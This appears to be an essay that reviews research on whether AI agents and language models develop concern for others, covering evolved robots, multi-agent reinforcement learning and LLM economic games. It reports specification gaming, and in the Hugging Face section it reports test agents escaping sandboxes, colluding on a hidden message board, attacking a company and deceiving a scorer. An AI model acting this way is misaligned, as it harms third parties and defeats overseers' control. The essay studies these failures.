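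A better test of motive would vary how much a stranger benefits from the model's help and how much helping interferes with the model's task, in a setting that doesn't resemble any well-known game. A model that gave weight to what the stranger wanted would help more as the benefit grew, and would still help, though less often, as helping interfered more with its task. None of these teams ran this test on models trained on different text and then given the same post-training, where any difference in how the models helped would have to come from the text.

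## How agents trained without human text treat each other

Soares argues against the hopeful view that a young mind could become kind if training rewarded it for getting along with others. Language models don't provide a clean test of this view, because they were trained on what people wrote about getting along. But researchers have also built many simpler agents that never saw human writing and learned only from their surroundings, one another and a score.

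### Robots that evolved to share

The clearest result comes from *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011), in which Waibel, Floreano and Keller bred simulated robots to test whether Hamilton's rule would predict when the robots shared food.

Eight robots at a time pushed food items towards a white wall in an arena half a metre wide. Each robot was controlled by a neural network with 33 connections, each set by one gene. One of the network's outputs determined whether the robot kept the credit for an item or shared it. A robot earned *c* points for keeping the credit. If it shared, it earned no points, and the other seven split *b* points equally. Robots with more points were more likely to pass on their genes, which the researchers recombined and mutated to make the next generation. Each population contained 1,600 robots and evolved for 500 generations.

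The researchers controlled relatedness by cloning. For an *r* of about 0.75, a group contained seven copies of one robot and a single outsider. A robot picked at random is one of the copies with probability 7/8, and a random companion is then another copy with probability 6/7, so the probability that both are copies is 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.75. The robots looked identical and couldn't remember past encounters, so they couldn't return favours or build reputations.

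Waibel and colleagues combined five levels of relatedness (*r*) with five ratios of *c* to *b* and ran 20 populations of each combination. Sharing became common when *r* exceeded *c*/*b* and rare when *r* was lower. When the two were equal, selection favoured neither choice, and sharing stayed around its starting rate of one half on average, drifting up in some populations and down in others. When *c*/*b* was 0.01, sharing was very common at every level of relatedness above zero, but unrelated robots still kept their food, although sharing it would have given the others a hundred times what the owner lost.

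The result fits the rule this closely partly because the researchers could set *r*, *b* and *c* themselves, which nobody can do with wild birds. Other simulations had similar results. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots paired with clones evolved to help each other, while robots paired with strangers evolved to help less often than they would have by accident. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an experiment by Waibel's team with small tokens that one robot could push and large ones that needed several. Unrelated robots chose the small tokens, while related robots worked together on the large ones even though this lowered their own fitness.

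Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, did not score their agents. Up to 2,500 agents lived on a grid, ate plants and could reproduce once they had enough energy, passing on a slightly mutated copy of their network. An agent could also give a neighbour one plant's worth of energy. Each agent could see which nearby agents were infants and which were its own offspring.

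Agents fed others more in worlds where being fed made a bigger difference to an infant's survival. The populations that fed others most also favoured their own offspring most, and differences in this selectivity accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the amount of feeding. These agents are a little like the aliens Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, who can sense kinship exactly and feel nothing for strangers. The link between benefit and feeding became much weaker when newborns appeared at random places on the grid, and somewhat weaker when agents couldn't recognise their own young.

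### Apples and beams

Agents trained by gradient descent have no relatives unless a designer adds them. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) gives agents "genes" and adds a share of other agents' rewards to each agent's own, in proportion to how similar their genes are. Two agents with a similarity of three quarters each receive their own payoff plus three quarters of the other's. This gives them a reason to cooperate under nearly the same condition as in Hamilton's rule, but only because the designer wrote kinship into the reward.

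In most experiments, each agent learns only from its own rewards. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies how such agents behave when their interests partly conflict. In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, but each player has a reason not to cooperate. The dilemma is sequential if cooperating is a way of behaving over many steps that the agents have to learn, instead of a single choice.

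In the game Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice disappears for a set time. Firing earns no points, but it can let the shooter collect apples without competition.

After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the rival for a long time. They were much less aggressive if apples were plentiful or a hit removed the rival only briefly. To see why, suppose a hypothetical agent collects one apple every ten steps while sharing the field and one every five steps when alone. Aiming and firing takes twenty steps, so the agent gives up two apples to do it. Removing the rival for fifty steps gains five extra apples, which more than makes up for the loss, but removing it for ten steps gains only one. If apples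 grow back faster than a single agent can pick them up, removing the rival gains nothing.

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents. Those that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive, since removing a rival brings more apples only later. Agents with larger networks were also more aggressive, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking up apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves got a larger reward if they were close together when one of them caught the prey. Here larger networks led to more cooperation, because hunting together was harder to learn than hunting alone.

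So a more capable agent was better at whatever behavior took skill and earned a high reward, which was sometimes cooperation and sometimes attack. The peaceful agents in Gathering showed no sign of consideration for their rivals. They had little to gain from attacking with the beam, and the same training with fewer apples produced agents that used it.

### Adding a dislike of inequality

A year later, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, changed the reward. They borrowed a formula that economists use to explain why people share money in experiments:

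reward = own points − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which the agent is ahead)

The average is over all the other players, and a player who isn't ahead counts as zero. The researchers describe the α and β terms as simple models of envy and guilt. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In a group of five, an agent with 10 points whose companions have 6 each would lose 0.2 points to guilt. If it had 6 and they each had 10, it would lose 20 points to envy. In the games, the agents compared recent earnings, not totals.

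In the Cleanup game, five agents collect apples from a field that depends on a distant water supply. Waste builds up in the water, and apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the field to clean it. Ordinary agents failed to keep the supply clean. In groups where every agent had the guilt term, two agents regularly did the cleaning and the group collected far more apples. But this worked only in groups with many guilty agents, because selfish agents could easily exploit the guilty ones.

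Envy worked better in Harvest, where apples grow back only if agents leave enough on the trees. Agents could fine one another, which took 1 point from the agent imposing the fine and 50 from its target. A single envious agent was enough to stop the others from overharvesting, though the fines destroyed much of what the group gained.

Hughes and colleagues chose the social rewards by hand. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) evolved them instead, and its agents learned their behaviour from those rewards by reinforcement learning. This is close to Byrnes's picture of the human brain, in which evolution supplies the rewards and people learn from them over a lifetime. Matching cooperative agents with one another was enough for the evolved rewards to promote cooperation, as long as agents had honest signals of who was cooperative. Altruism in animals also requires this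 kind of matching, called positive assortment.

### Getting the reward without serving its purpose

Adding a social reward doesn't guarantee the behaviour a designer intended, because an agent can satisfy a reward as written but defeat its purpose. Researchers call this specification gaming. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles to hit them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

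Byrnes expects something similar from a powerful AI whose reward is meant to make it kind, such as drugging a person to make them happy. The inequality formula shows how this could happen with a social reward. Hughes and colleagues tested their agents in a small game where one player starts with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer player can press a button to remove the richer one's uncollected apples. If the richer player collects 20 apples and the poorer one 10, then with α = 5 the poorer player's reward is 10 − 50 = −40. If the poorer player removes the other's apples at the start, its reward is 10.

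Envious agents pressed the button, although it gave them no apples. The researchers had not tried to make agents generous in this game, and some people behave the same way, so this alone isn't specification gaming. But if a designer relied on a dislike of inequality to make agents share, the agents could reduce inequality by destroying a neighbour's food instead. Soares's claim that small details decide whether a social motive is kind seems quite plausible here, since changing guilt to envy was enough to make the difference.

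### Learning from varied partners

Later researchers tried to get cooperation by changing whom an agent meets. Selfish learners usually fail to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even when cooperation would earn them more points. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, used a version in which helping subtracts 2 points from the helper and gives the partner 4, and each round has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another. Reciprocating with a reciprocator earns more than refusing once that chance exceeds 50 per cent. But early in training both players act more or less at random, so refusing to help leaves a player 2 points better off each round whatever the partner does, and both learn to refuse before either has learned to respond to the other.

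During training, Baker made each agent share its partner's rewards to a random extent and left it unsure how much. Because an agent didn't know whether its partner was friendly, it had to watch what the partner did. When the agents were later tested with purely selfish rewards, they cooperated with one another and punished partners who always defected. In a three-player version, they also treated a stranger according to how they had seen it treat someone else, a simple form of indirect reciprocity.

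*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that learned to cooperate without any shared reward. The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half the time against another learning agent and half the time against a fixed program with randomly chosen habits, such as cooperating 30 per cent of the time after a betrayal. They were not told which kind of partner they had. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting, and so did agents that received a label identifying each partner.

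By taking the process apart, Weis and colleagues found that it works like this:

1. Varied partners teach an agent to work out whom it is playing and adjust within a single game.
2. This makes the agent open to extortion. A second agent can train it to cooperate while giving back less than it receives.
3. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and they end up cooperating.

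Two agents can therefore come to cooperate steadily without ever caring about each other, like the unsympathetic trading partners in Yudkowsky's 2009 essay.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, give the partner's outcome some weight. Their agent never sees what its partner earns. It estimates how well the partner is doing by imagining itself in the partner's position and applying the judgement it has learned about its own prospects:

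value of an action = value to me + α × (value to me if I were my partner)

This is a mathematical version of the empathy shortcut that Soares attributes to humans. But changing the plus sign to a minus in the same method produces an agent that tries to make its partner worse off. Morri and colleagues train both versions and have the agent switch between them depending on how the partner behaves. A single agent of this kind can get ordinary selfish learners to cooperate. Accurate information about the partner's situation was equally useful for helping and for punishing, and the designers decided when the agent would do each.

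Researchers also use varied partners to teach agents teamwork. *PopGen* (2026) reports that training with a larger and more varied set of partners improves an agent's results with the most difficult partners it hasn't met before. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) also varies the surroundings, in the cooking game Overcooked. The players in these experiments share a single team reward, so none of them can gain by treating a partner badly.

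### A partner who can no longer repay

An agent may cooperate because doing so benefits it, or because it values its partner's welfare. When the partner can return favours and retaliate, both motives lead to much the same behaviour. Researchers can distinguish them by making the partner unable to do either and checking whether the agent still helps.

Nobody can retaliate after the last round of a game. Baker notes that an agent trained against tit-for-tat in a game of fixed length learns to cooperate until the last round and then defect. With Baker's payoffs, ten rounds of cooperation earn 20 points, and nine rounds of cooperation followed by a defection earn 22.

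Weis and colleagues' agents behaved similarly towards the fixed programs. An agent loses nothing by defecting against a program that doesn't play anything like tit-for-tat, and once the agents had recognised such a program, they defected against it most of the time. This fits the view that they cooperated with other learners only because it increased their own reward. But half of their training had rewarded them for exploiting these programs, so the result doesn't show how they would treat a powerless partner of a kind they had never encountered.

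Some agents help partners who can do nothing for them. Hughes and colleagues built a version of the dictator game in which one player has all the apples and can press a button to send the remaining apples to the other player. Selfish agents never pressed it. Agents with the guilt term sometimes did, although this could only reduce the number of apples they ate.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, studied this kind of helping more thoroughly. One agent has food and can either eat it or pass it on. Its partner can't act at all and gets hungry unless the first agent feeds it. Each agent has a "drive", a number that rises with hunger, and the first agent's reward is any reduction in its drive. The researchers compared agents that knew nothing about the partner's hunger, agents that could see it, and agents whose own drive included half of the partner's:

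drive = own hunger + 0.5 × partner's hunger

In the simplest version, being hungry adds about 2.94 to an agent's drive, and a well-fed agent that doesn't eat has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry. Passing the food to its partner therefore raises the agent's expected drive from its own hunger by about 0.29. Without the second term, the agent gets nothing in return, so it should always eat. The second term lowers the agent's drive by about 1.47 when it feeds a hungry partner, which outweighs the 0.29 and makes passing the better choice.

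Trained agents that didn't share their partner's hunger rarely passed food, whether or not they could see that hunger. Agents that shared the hunger fed their partners regularly, and those that could also see it fed them at the right moments. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found the same pattern in a small planning agent. When Sanyal switched off the link between the partner's distress and the agent's own state, the helping stopped. Even with the link on, a rescue wasn't guaranteed when the agent needed more energy to stay alive.

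These experiments support Byrnes's claim that knowing about another's suffering isn't enough to motivate an agent to help without a reward that makes the suffering matter to it. They leave open whether ordinary social training could produce such a motive, because the partner was powerless from the start and the agents never had a chance to form a habit of helping.

A proper test would train agents with selfish rewards among partners who can return help and retaliate, then pair them with a partner who visibly can do neither, in a situation that training never covered. No published study seems to have done this. If the agents kept helping, researchers would still have to check that the agents had detected the change and that they helped more when the partner needed it more. Otherwise the helping might only be a habit, and further training would probably remove it once it no longer increased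 their reward.

### How much carries over to larger models

Waibel's robots shared because evolution acted on groups of clones. Training an AI model involves nothing similar, so the experiment is better evidence about the origins of animal altruism than about what gradient descent will produce. It does rule out the idea that kindness needs a complicated brain or a gene for altruism, since 33 connections were enough to produce sharing that lowered a robot's own fitness. But this sharing is far from the kindness at issue here, because the robots had no representation of what the others wanted.

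The gradient-trained agents have a different limitation. Leibo's networks had two layers of 32 units, and each learned a single game, either gathering apples while able to fire a beam at a rival or hunting prey alongside another wolf. An agent that meets only one kind of situation can do well with a few habits that fit it. It gains nothing from a general concern for others, because it never has to decide how to treat anyone in a new situation. Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that language models have more general dispositions. The failure of small agents to become kind is therefore only weak evidence that a much larger one would fail in a richer world.

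The experiments are more informative about what an added social reward needs. Yoshida and Man first gave their agents direct access to the partner's hunger, which no developer can give an AI for a human user. They then had the agents infer it from a simulated facial expression. Each agent learned how its own expressions matched its own hunger and used this to read its partner's. In one of the games, pairs survived for about 2,800 steps when the agent both read its partner's hunger this way and shared it, compared with about 340 when the agent only read it.

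This worked because both agents turned hunger into expressions in exactly the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI isn't similar to a person in this way. A language model can still learn from text what people's expressions and words usually mean, but it would also need something that makes people's distress matter to it. In these small agents, that came from the designers or from evolution acting on the rewards.

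## What each side predicts, and what has been observed so far

Yudkowsky and Soares, Byrnes, and people who think AIs learn kindness from human text all disagree about where kindness comes from, so they should also disagree about when an AI will show it. The table compares what they expect in five situations. "Stated" means a supporter has said roughly this, and "inferred" means it follows from their argument but they haven't said it.

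| Situation | Yudkowsky and Soares | Byrnes | Text passes kindness on |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant in ordinary use | Kind (stated) | Kind, because it imitates people (stated) | Kind (stated) |
| Someone can't repay the model, and it believes nobody is watching | Unreliable (inferred) | Mostly kind if imitation drives its behaviour, unkind if outcome-based training does (inferred) | Mostly kind, because the same character is acting (inferred) |
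| More outcome-based training | Any kindness becomes less secure (inferred) | Slightly more ruthless at first, much more in the long run (stated) | Little change, unless training rewards what an unkind character would do (inferred) |
| Agents trained without human text | Not kind (inferred) | Ruthless, unless programmers add something like human social rewards (stated) | No reason to expect kindness (inferred) |
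| Internal features for self and others | Little overlap (stated) | Overlap is possible but doesn't produce lasting concern by itself (stated) | Much overlap, because the assistant comes from characters in text (stated) |

Researchers have some evidence on the last two rows. Small agents trained without text helped a powerless partner only when their designers rewarded them for it, but all three positions predict that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used nearly the same emotion concepts for itself and for others, which counts against Soares's prediction but not against Byrnes's.

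### Kind conduct in ordinary use

All three positions predict that an assistant will be kind in everyday conversations, so observing this hardly helps to choose between them. If you consider the three equally likely, and the probability of a kind assistant is 90, 95 and 98 per cent under them, then seeing one changes your confidence from 33 per cent in each to about 32, 34 and 35 per cent. A thousand more kind answers add little, because they mostly repeat the same observation.

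Liron, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, was surprised that a coding agent could be so capable and still so friendly, and he raised the subject with Byrnes in early 2026. Byrnes answered that Claude's apparent niceness isn't evidence either way about more powerful AI. Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar view in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that AI can look humane in the situations it was trained for, but think this is fairly weak evidence of what it will do when it is smarter and has far more options.

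Liron used to think that an AI doing any task, even making a cup of coffee, would try to optimise the universe. He gave this up after watching agents finish their work and wait for the next command. Yudkowsky and Soares published the supplement in 2025, when assistants were already polite, so their prediction about ordinary use had no risk of being wrong. It would have been more informative if they had made it before anyone had seen AIs behave kindly.

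### Cooperation with and without reasoning training

The two sides' predictions are more likely to differ on the effect of outcome-based training. Developers use a lot of it to produce reasoning models, which several teams have compared with ordinary assistants.

The experiments in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* included a public goods game for four players. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a shared pool, which the experimenters double and divide equally. If all four contribute, each ends up with 200 points, but a player who keeps the points while the other three contribute gets 250. The models also played a prisoner's dilemma, in which a partner receives double whatever a player gives up, and the dictator game. Every model played each game 100 times:

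| Models compared (ordinary → reasoning) | Contributed in public goods game | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Average share given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% | 41% → 32% |

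Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 did better than GPT-4o by free-riding, but each o1 added lowered the group's total.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a game for 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally within each group. Players could choose a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people in a similar experiment. The reasoning models contributed less: 5.4 for o1-mini, 9.2 for o1-preview and between 9.3 and 12.6 for o3-mini. o1-mini contributed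 five tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions, while none of the ordinary models did so in any of theirs.

These results look like what Byrnes would predict, but reasoning models also think at length before they answer, and thinking can lower cooperation without any further training. When researchers made GPT-4o work through 15 steps before deciding, its contribution rate fell from 96 to 33 per cent. The model generated the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, which partly decided the answer in advance. The Claude comparison in the table also uses the same network with thinking off and on, so it can show the effect of thinking but not the effect of the training that taught the model to think.

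More reasoning doesn't always reduce giving. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting, 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. The 12.6 figure comes from a single run, in which about 30 per cent of contributions were five tokens or fewer.

### How much kindness the games can detect

Suppose a player values each point someone else gets at a fraction *w* of a point for itself. In the four-player game, contributing 100 points leaves the player 50 worse off and gives the others 150 in total, so contributing is worthwhile if 150*w* > 50, or *w* > 1/3. In the seven-player game, *w* has to exceed about 0.56 if everyone has joined the same group. A player with a *w* of 0.1 would keep everything, as a selfish player would, even though 0.1 is far more kindness than Christiano thinks people would need to survive.

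The same models looked less selfish in the dictator game. A selfish player gives nothing, but the reasoning models gave away between 28 and 42 per cent, about as much as people do or more. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in either of the other games but still gave more than a quarter of its points here, so its training had not made it consistently selfish. It may have been evening out the shares, since the partner in the dictator game starts with nothing, while players in the other two games all start with 100 points.

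It is also unclear whether the ordinary models contributed out of kindness. Llama 3.3 70B, the most generous model in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, wrote that one contribution would raise the project's earnings and so its own payoff. With all seven players in one group, a player gets back only 0.23 of a token for each token contributed, apart from any rewards other players might add. Llama may have contributed partly because it misunderstood the game. If so, a model that calculated this return correctly would contribute less without caring any less about the other players.

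### Newer models

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested a later generation. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners, and compared them with Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. The newer models cooperated in 52 to 57 per cent of rounds, and the older ones in between 43 and 57 per cent, so there was no general collapse.

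The newer models cooperated selectively, 91 per cent of the time with generous partners but only 18 per cent with partners whose strategy was to take more than they gave. They also made fewer mistakes about the rules. In a second game, where cooperating was best for the player whatever the partner did, the newer models always cooperated, while the older ones did so only about 60 per cent of the time.

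*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Reasoning models cooperated when a good reputation would benefit them later and didn't when it couldn't, while chat models sometimes cooperated even without a benefit to themselves. The reasoning models in *SODE* (2026) often calculated the payoff of one round by itself, which led them to defect when cooperating would have earned more over time. Most of them also adjusted to their partner more than ordinary models did, though OLMo hardly adjusted at all.

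A model can become more sensitive to incentives without becoming less kind. But people most need an AI to be kind when they have nothing to offer it, and an AI whose cooperation depends on incentives would not help them then.

In the one-round prisoner's dilemma in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The models that defected switched to cooperating when the prompt said that their partner was similar to them, usually at a similarity score between 60 and 80 per cent. A selfish player could also have reason to switch. In the game that de Melo and colleagues used, two cooperators get 5 points each, two defectors get 3 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 7 while the cooperator gets 2. If the partner makes the same choice as the player with probability *s*, cooperating earns 2 + 3*s* on average and defecting earns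 7 − 4*s*. Cooperating is better when *s* exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

The last round of a long game is more relevant to kindness than earlier rounds, because the partner can no longer repay or punish the model. Against generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated with partners who had a good reputation. With partners who had a bad reputation, it cooperated more often if the partner's face showed cooperative emotions.

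All three are reasoning models, so reasoning training doesn't by itself determine what a model does when its partner can't respond. Claude's choice fits the view that text and character training can give a model a lasting disposition, but Claude could also have been following a rule of returning good for good. GPT-5.2 may have given its partner some weight and still defected. Defecting gained it 2 points and left the partner 3 points worse off, so concern for the partner would have changed its decision only if *w* had been above 2/3.

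None of these experiments isolates outcome-based training. De Melo and colleagues point out that their two generations of models also differ in training data, size and safety training. The newer models also had to explain every choice, while the older ones did so only in separate runs. *CoopEval* (2026) argues that optimising a model on one-round dilemmas tends to produce defection, because defecting always scores higher in them. But developers mostly reward success at tasks such as mathematics and programming, so the argument doesn't apply directly to how they train models.

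Byrnes wouldn't expect a large effect yet. He told Liron that this training can bring in "a little bit of ruthlessness", especially in early versions such as o3, and that companies have since learned to limit the damage. He still thinks models get nearly all their abilities from pretraining, partly because one paper found that when a reasoning model answers correctly on its first attempt, the model it was trained from can usually reach the same answer within a thousand attempts. He warns, though, that researchers outside the companies may not know the latest methods. The weak effects in newer models are therefore consistent with both his position and the view that a kind character survives this training.

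### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research model was mainly responsible. An investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack (METR, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on the entire test, then spent days trying to make the scoring program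 accept it. Hugging Face had concluded that the purpose was to steal the answers, according to a statement quoted in Zvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, but METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

The agents were pursuing a narrow goal, and any concern they had for the people affected was too weak to stop most of them. It is harder to tell whether they had any. Comments on the LessWrong page for the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, quote one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it, and mention another that had uploaded malicious data but vetoed a plan to deceive people. The test also put unusual pressure on the agents. Their instructions were to hack, and by one estimate 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to break into in the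 intended way. METR could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it, so nobody outside the company could check how it would behave under less pressure.

Some readers saw the agents' behaviour as misdirected concern. The forum post *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal* argues that the agents chose loyalty to one another over loyalty to humans. Some agents did take risks for the group and wrote about honour and fairness. But many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they had nearly used up their budgets or believed their own attempt was already spoiled. Willingness to help under those conditions is weak evidence of real concern, even for other agents.

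None of the works on the three positions discusses the attack, but their arguments suggest how each would explain it. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably say that the agents wanted something that had accompanied success in training, and that this did not include what the people who set the task wanted. A member of the LessWrong team made this argument in the comments, writing that others had predicted such behaviour long ago, though he had not foreseen the reasoning the agents would give.

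Byrnes expects an AI that is rewarded by a score to care about the score, and these agents put great effort into deceiving the scoring program. He also expects such an AI to hide from people whenever they can withhold the reward. The investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to avoid being detected by humans. In this test, however, the agents believed a program decided whether they succeeded, so they had less reason to hide from people.

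Someone who thinks AI learns kindness from text could say that a prompt about hacking, with safeguards reduced, brought out a character who belongs in a hacker gang. The talk of honour fits this explanation quite well. But if it is right, the kind character is easy to displace. More than half of the agents joined the attack, which is a serious problem for anyone who expects kindness learned from text to restrain AI agents reliably.

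In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to find out which motives drove the worst incidents and how training and working conditions produced those motives.

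### Observations that would change minds

Researchers could directly test the disagreement between Byrnes and those who expect a kind character learned from human text to survive further training. They would give copies of one pretrained model different amounts of outcome-based training, with the same character training for all, and then check how each copy treats people who can't do anything for it in return. They would also need to control how long the copies think before acting. This could be done now with open models. If kindness fell steadily as outcome-based training increased, even though no task rewarded harming anyone, people who expect the character to survive should lose confidence. If kindness stayed the same in a model that had learned to solve problems the pretrained version had essentially no chance of solving, Byrnes has said he might be confused.

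The games are a poor measure here because models recognise them and only strong concern affects the choice. A better test would hide the decision inside an ordinary job. For example, an agent clearing space on a server might find that the quickest method would delete a stranger's work, and that nobody would know who had done it. If the agent protected the work only when the stranger's loss would be at least ten times its own loss from saving it, it would be giving the stranger's interests about a tenth of the weight it gives its own.

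Researchers can run this test on current models too, comparing the agent's choices when it believes it is being watched with its choices when it doesn't. If the weight hardly changed, that would favour the view that the kind character is acting throughout, while if it disappeared when the agent thought it was alone, that would favour Byrnes or Yudkowsky and Soares. The test can't settle Christiano's dispute with Soares about a millionth or a trillionth, because detecting a weight that small would require offering the agent a trade of a million to one or more, and any habit or mistake would affect its choice more than the weight did.

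OpenAI could also rerun the July attack in a sealed copy of the systems involved, changing one condition at a time. If the break-ins stopped when every task was solvable, the pressure of an impossible test would explain more of the attack than the agents' general disposition. If the agents stopped only when they could see that a particular person would suffer, they would seem to have some concern that harm to a company didn't trigger. If neither change made any difference, a lack of kindness would be the more likely explanation. OpenAI could do this with existing models, but outsiders would need its permission to use the main model.

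Yudkowsky and Soares would be harder to persuade, because they discount good conduct in situations like those used in training. Researchers can begin to test the part of their argument that concerns reflection. They could let a model choose training data for its successor and see whether it protects the successor's concern for people when doing so makes the successor less capable. They could also look for the mechanism inside a network that produces considerate acts, and check whether it still works in unfamiliar situations where training never rewarded consideration. Good results would make it more reasonable to trust what assistants do now. They still wouldn't show what an AI would do if it could manage without people, and nobody can safely run a real test of that.

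Byrnes's long-run prediction is also hard to test. He expects kindness to fade as an AI keeps learning things that no human knows, and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that current language models can't do this for long. Researchers could try a short version by having a model master a programming language invented for the experiment, training it on whatever code works and testing its kindness after each round. A few rounds without any decline would be mildly reassuring. The full test needs an AI that can keep learning for the equivalent of centuries, and if Byrnes is right, such an AI would be too dangerous to run.
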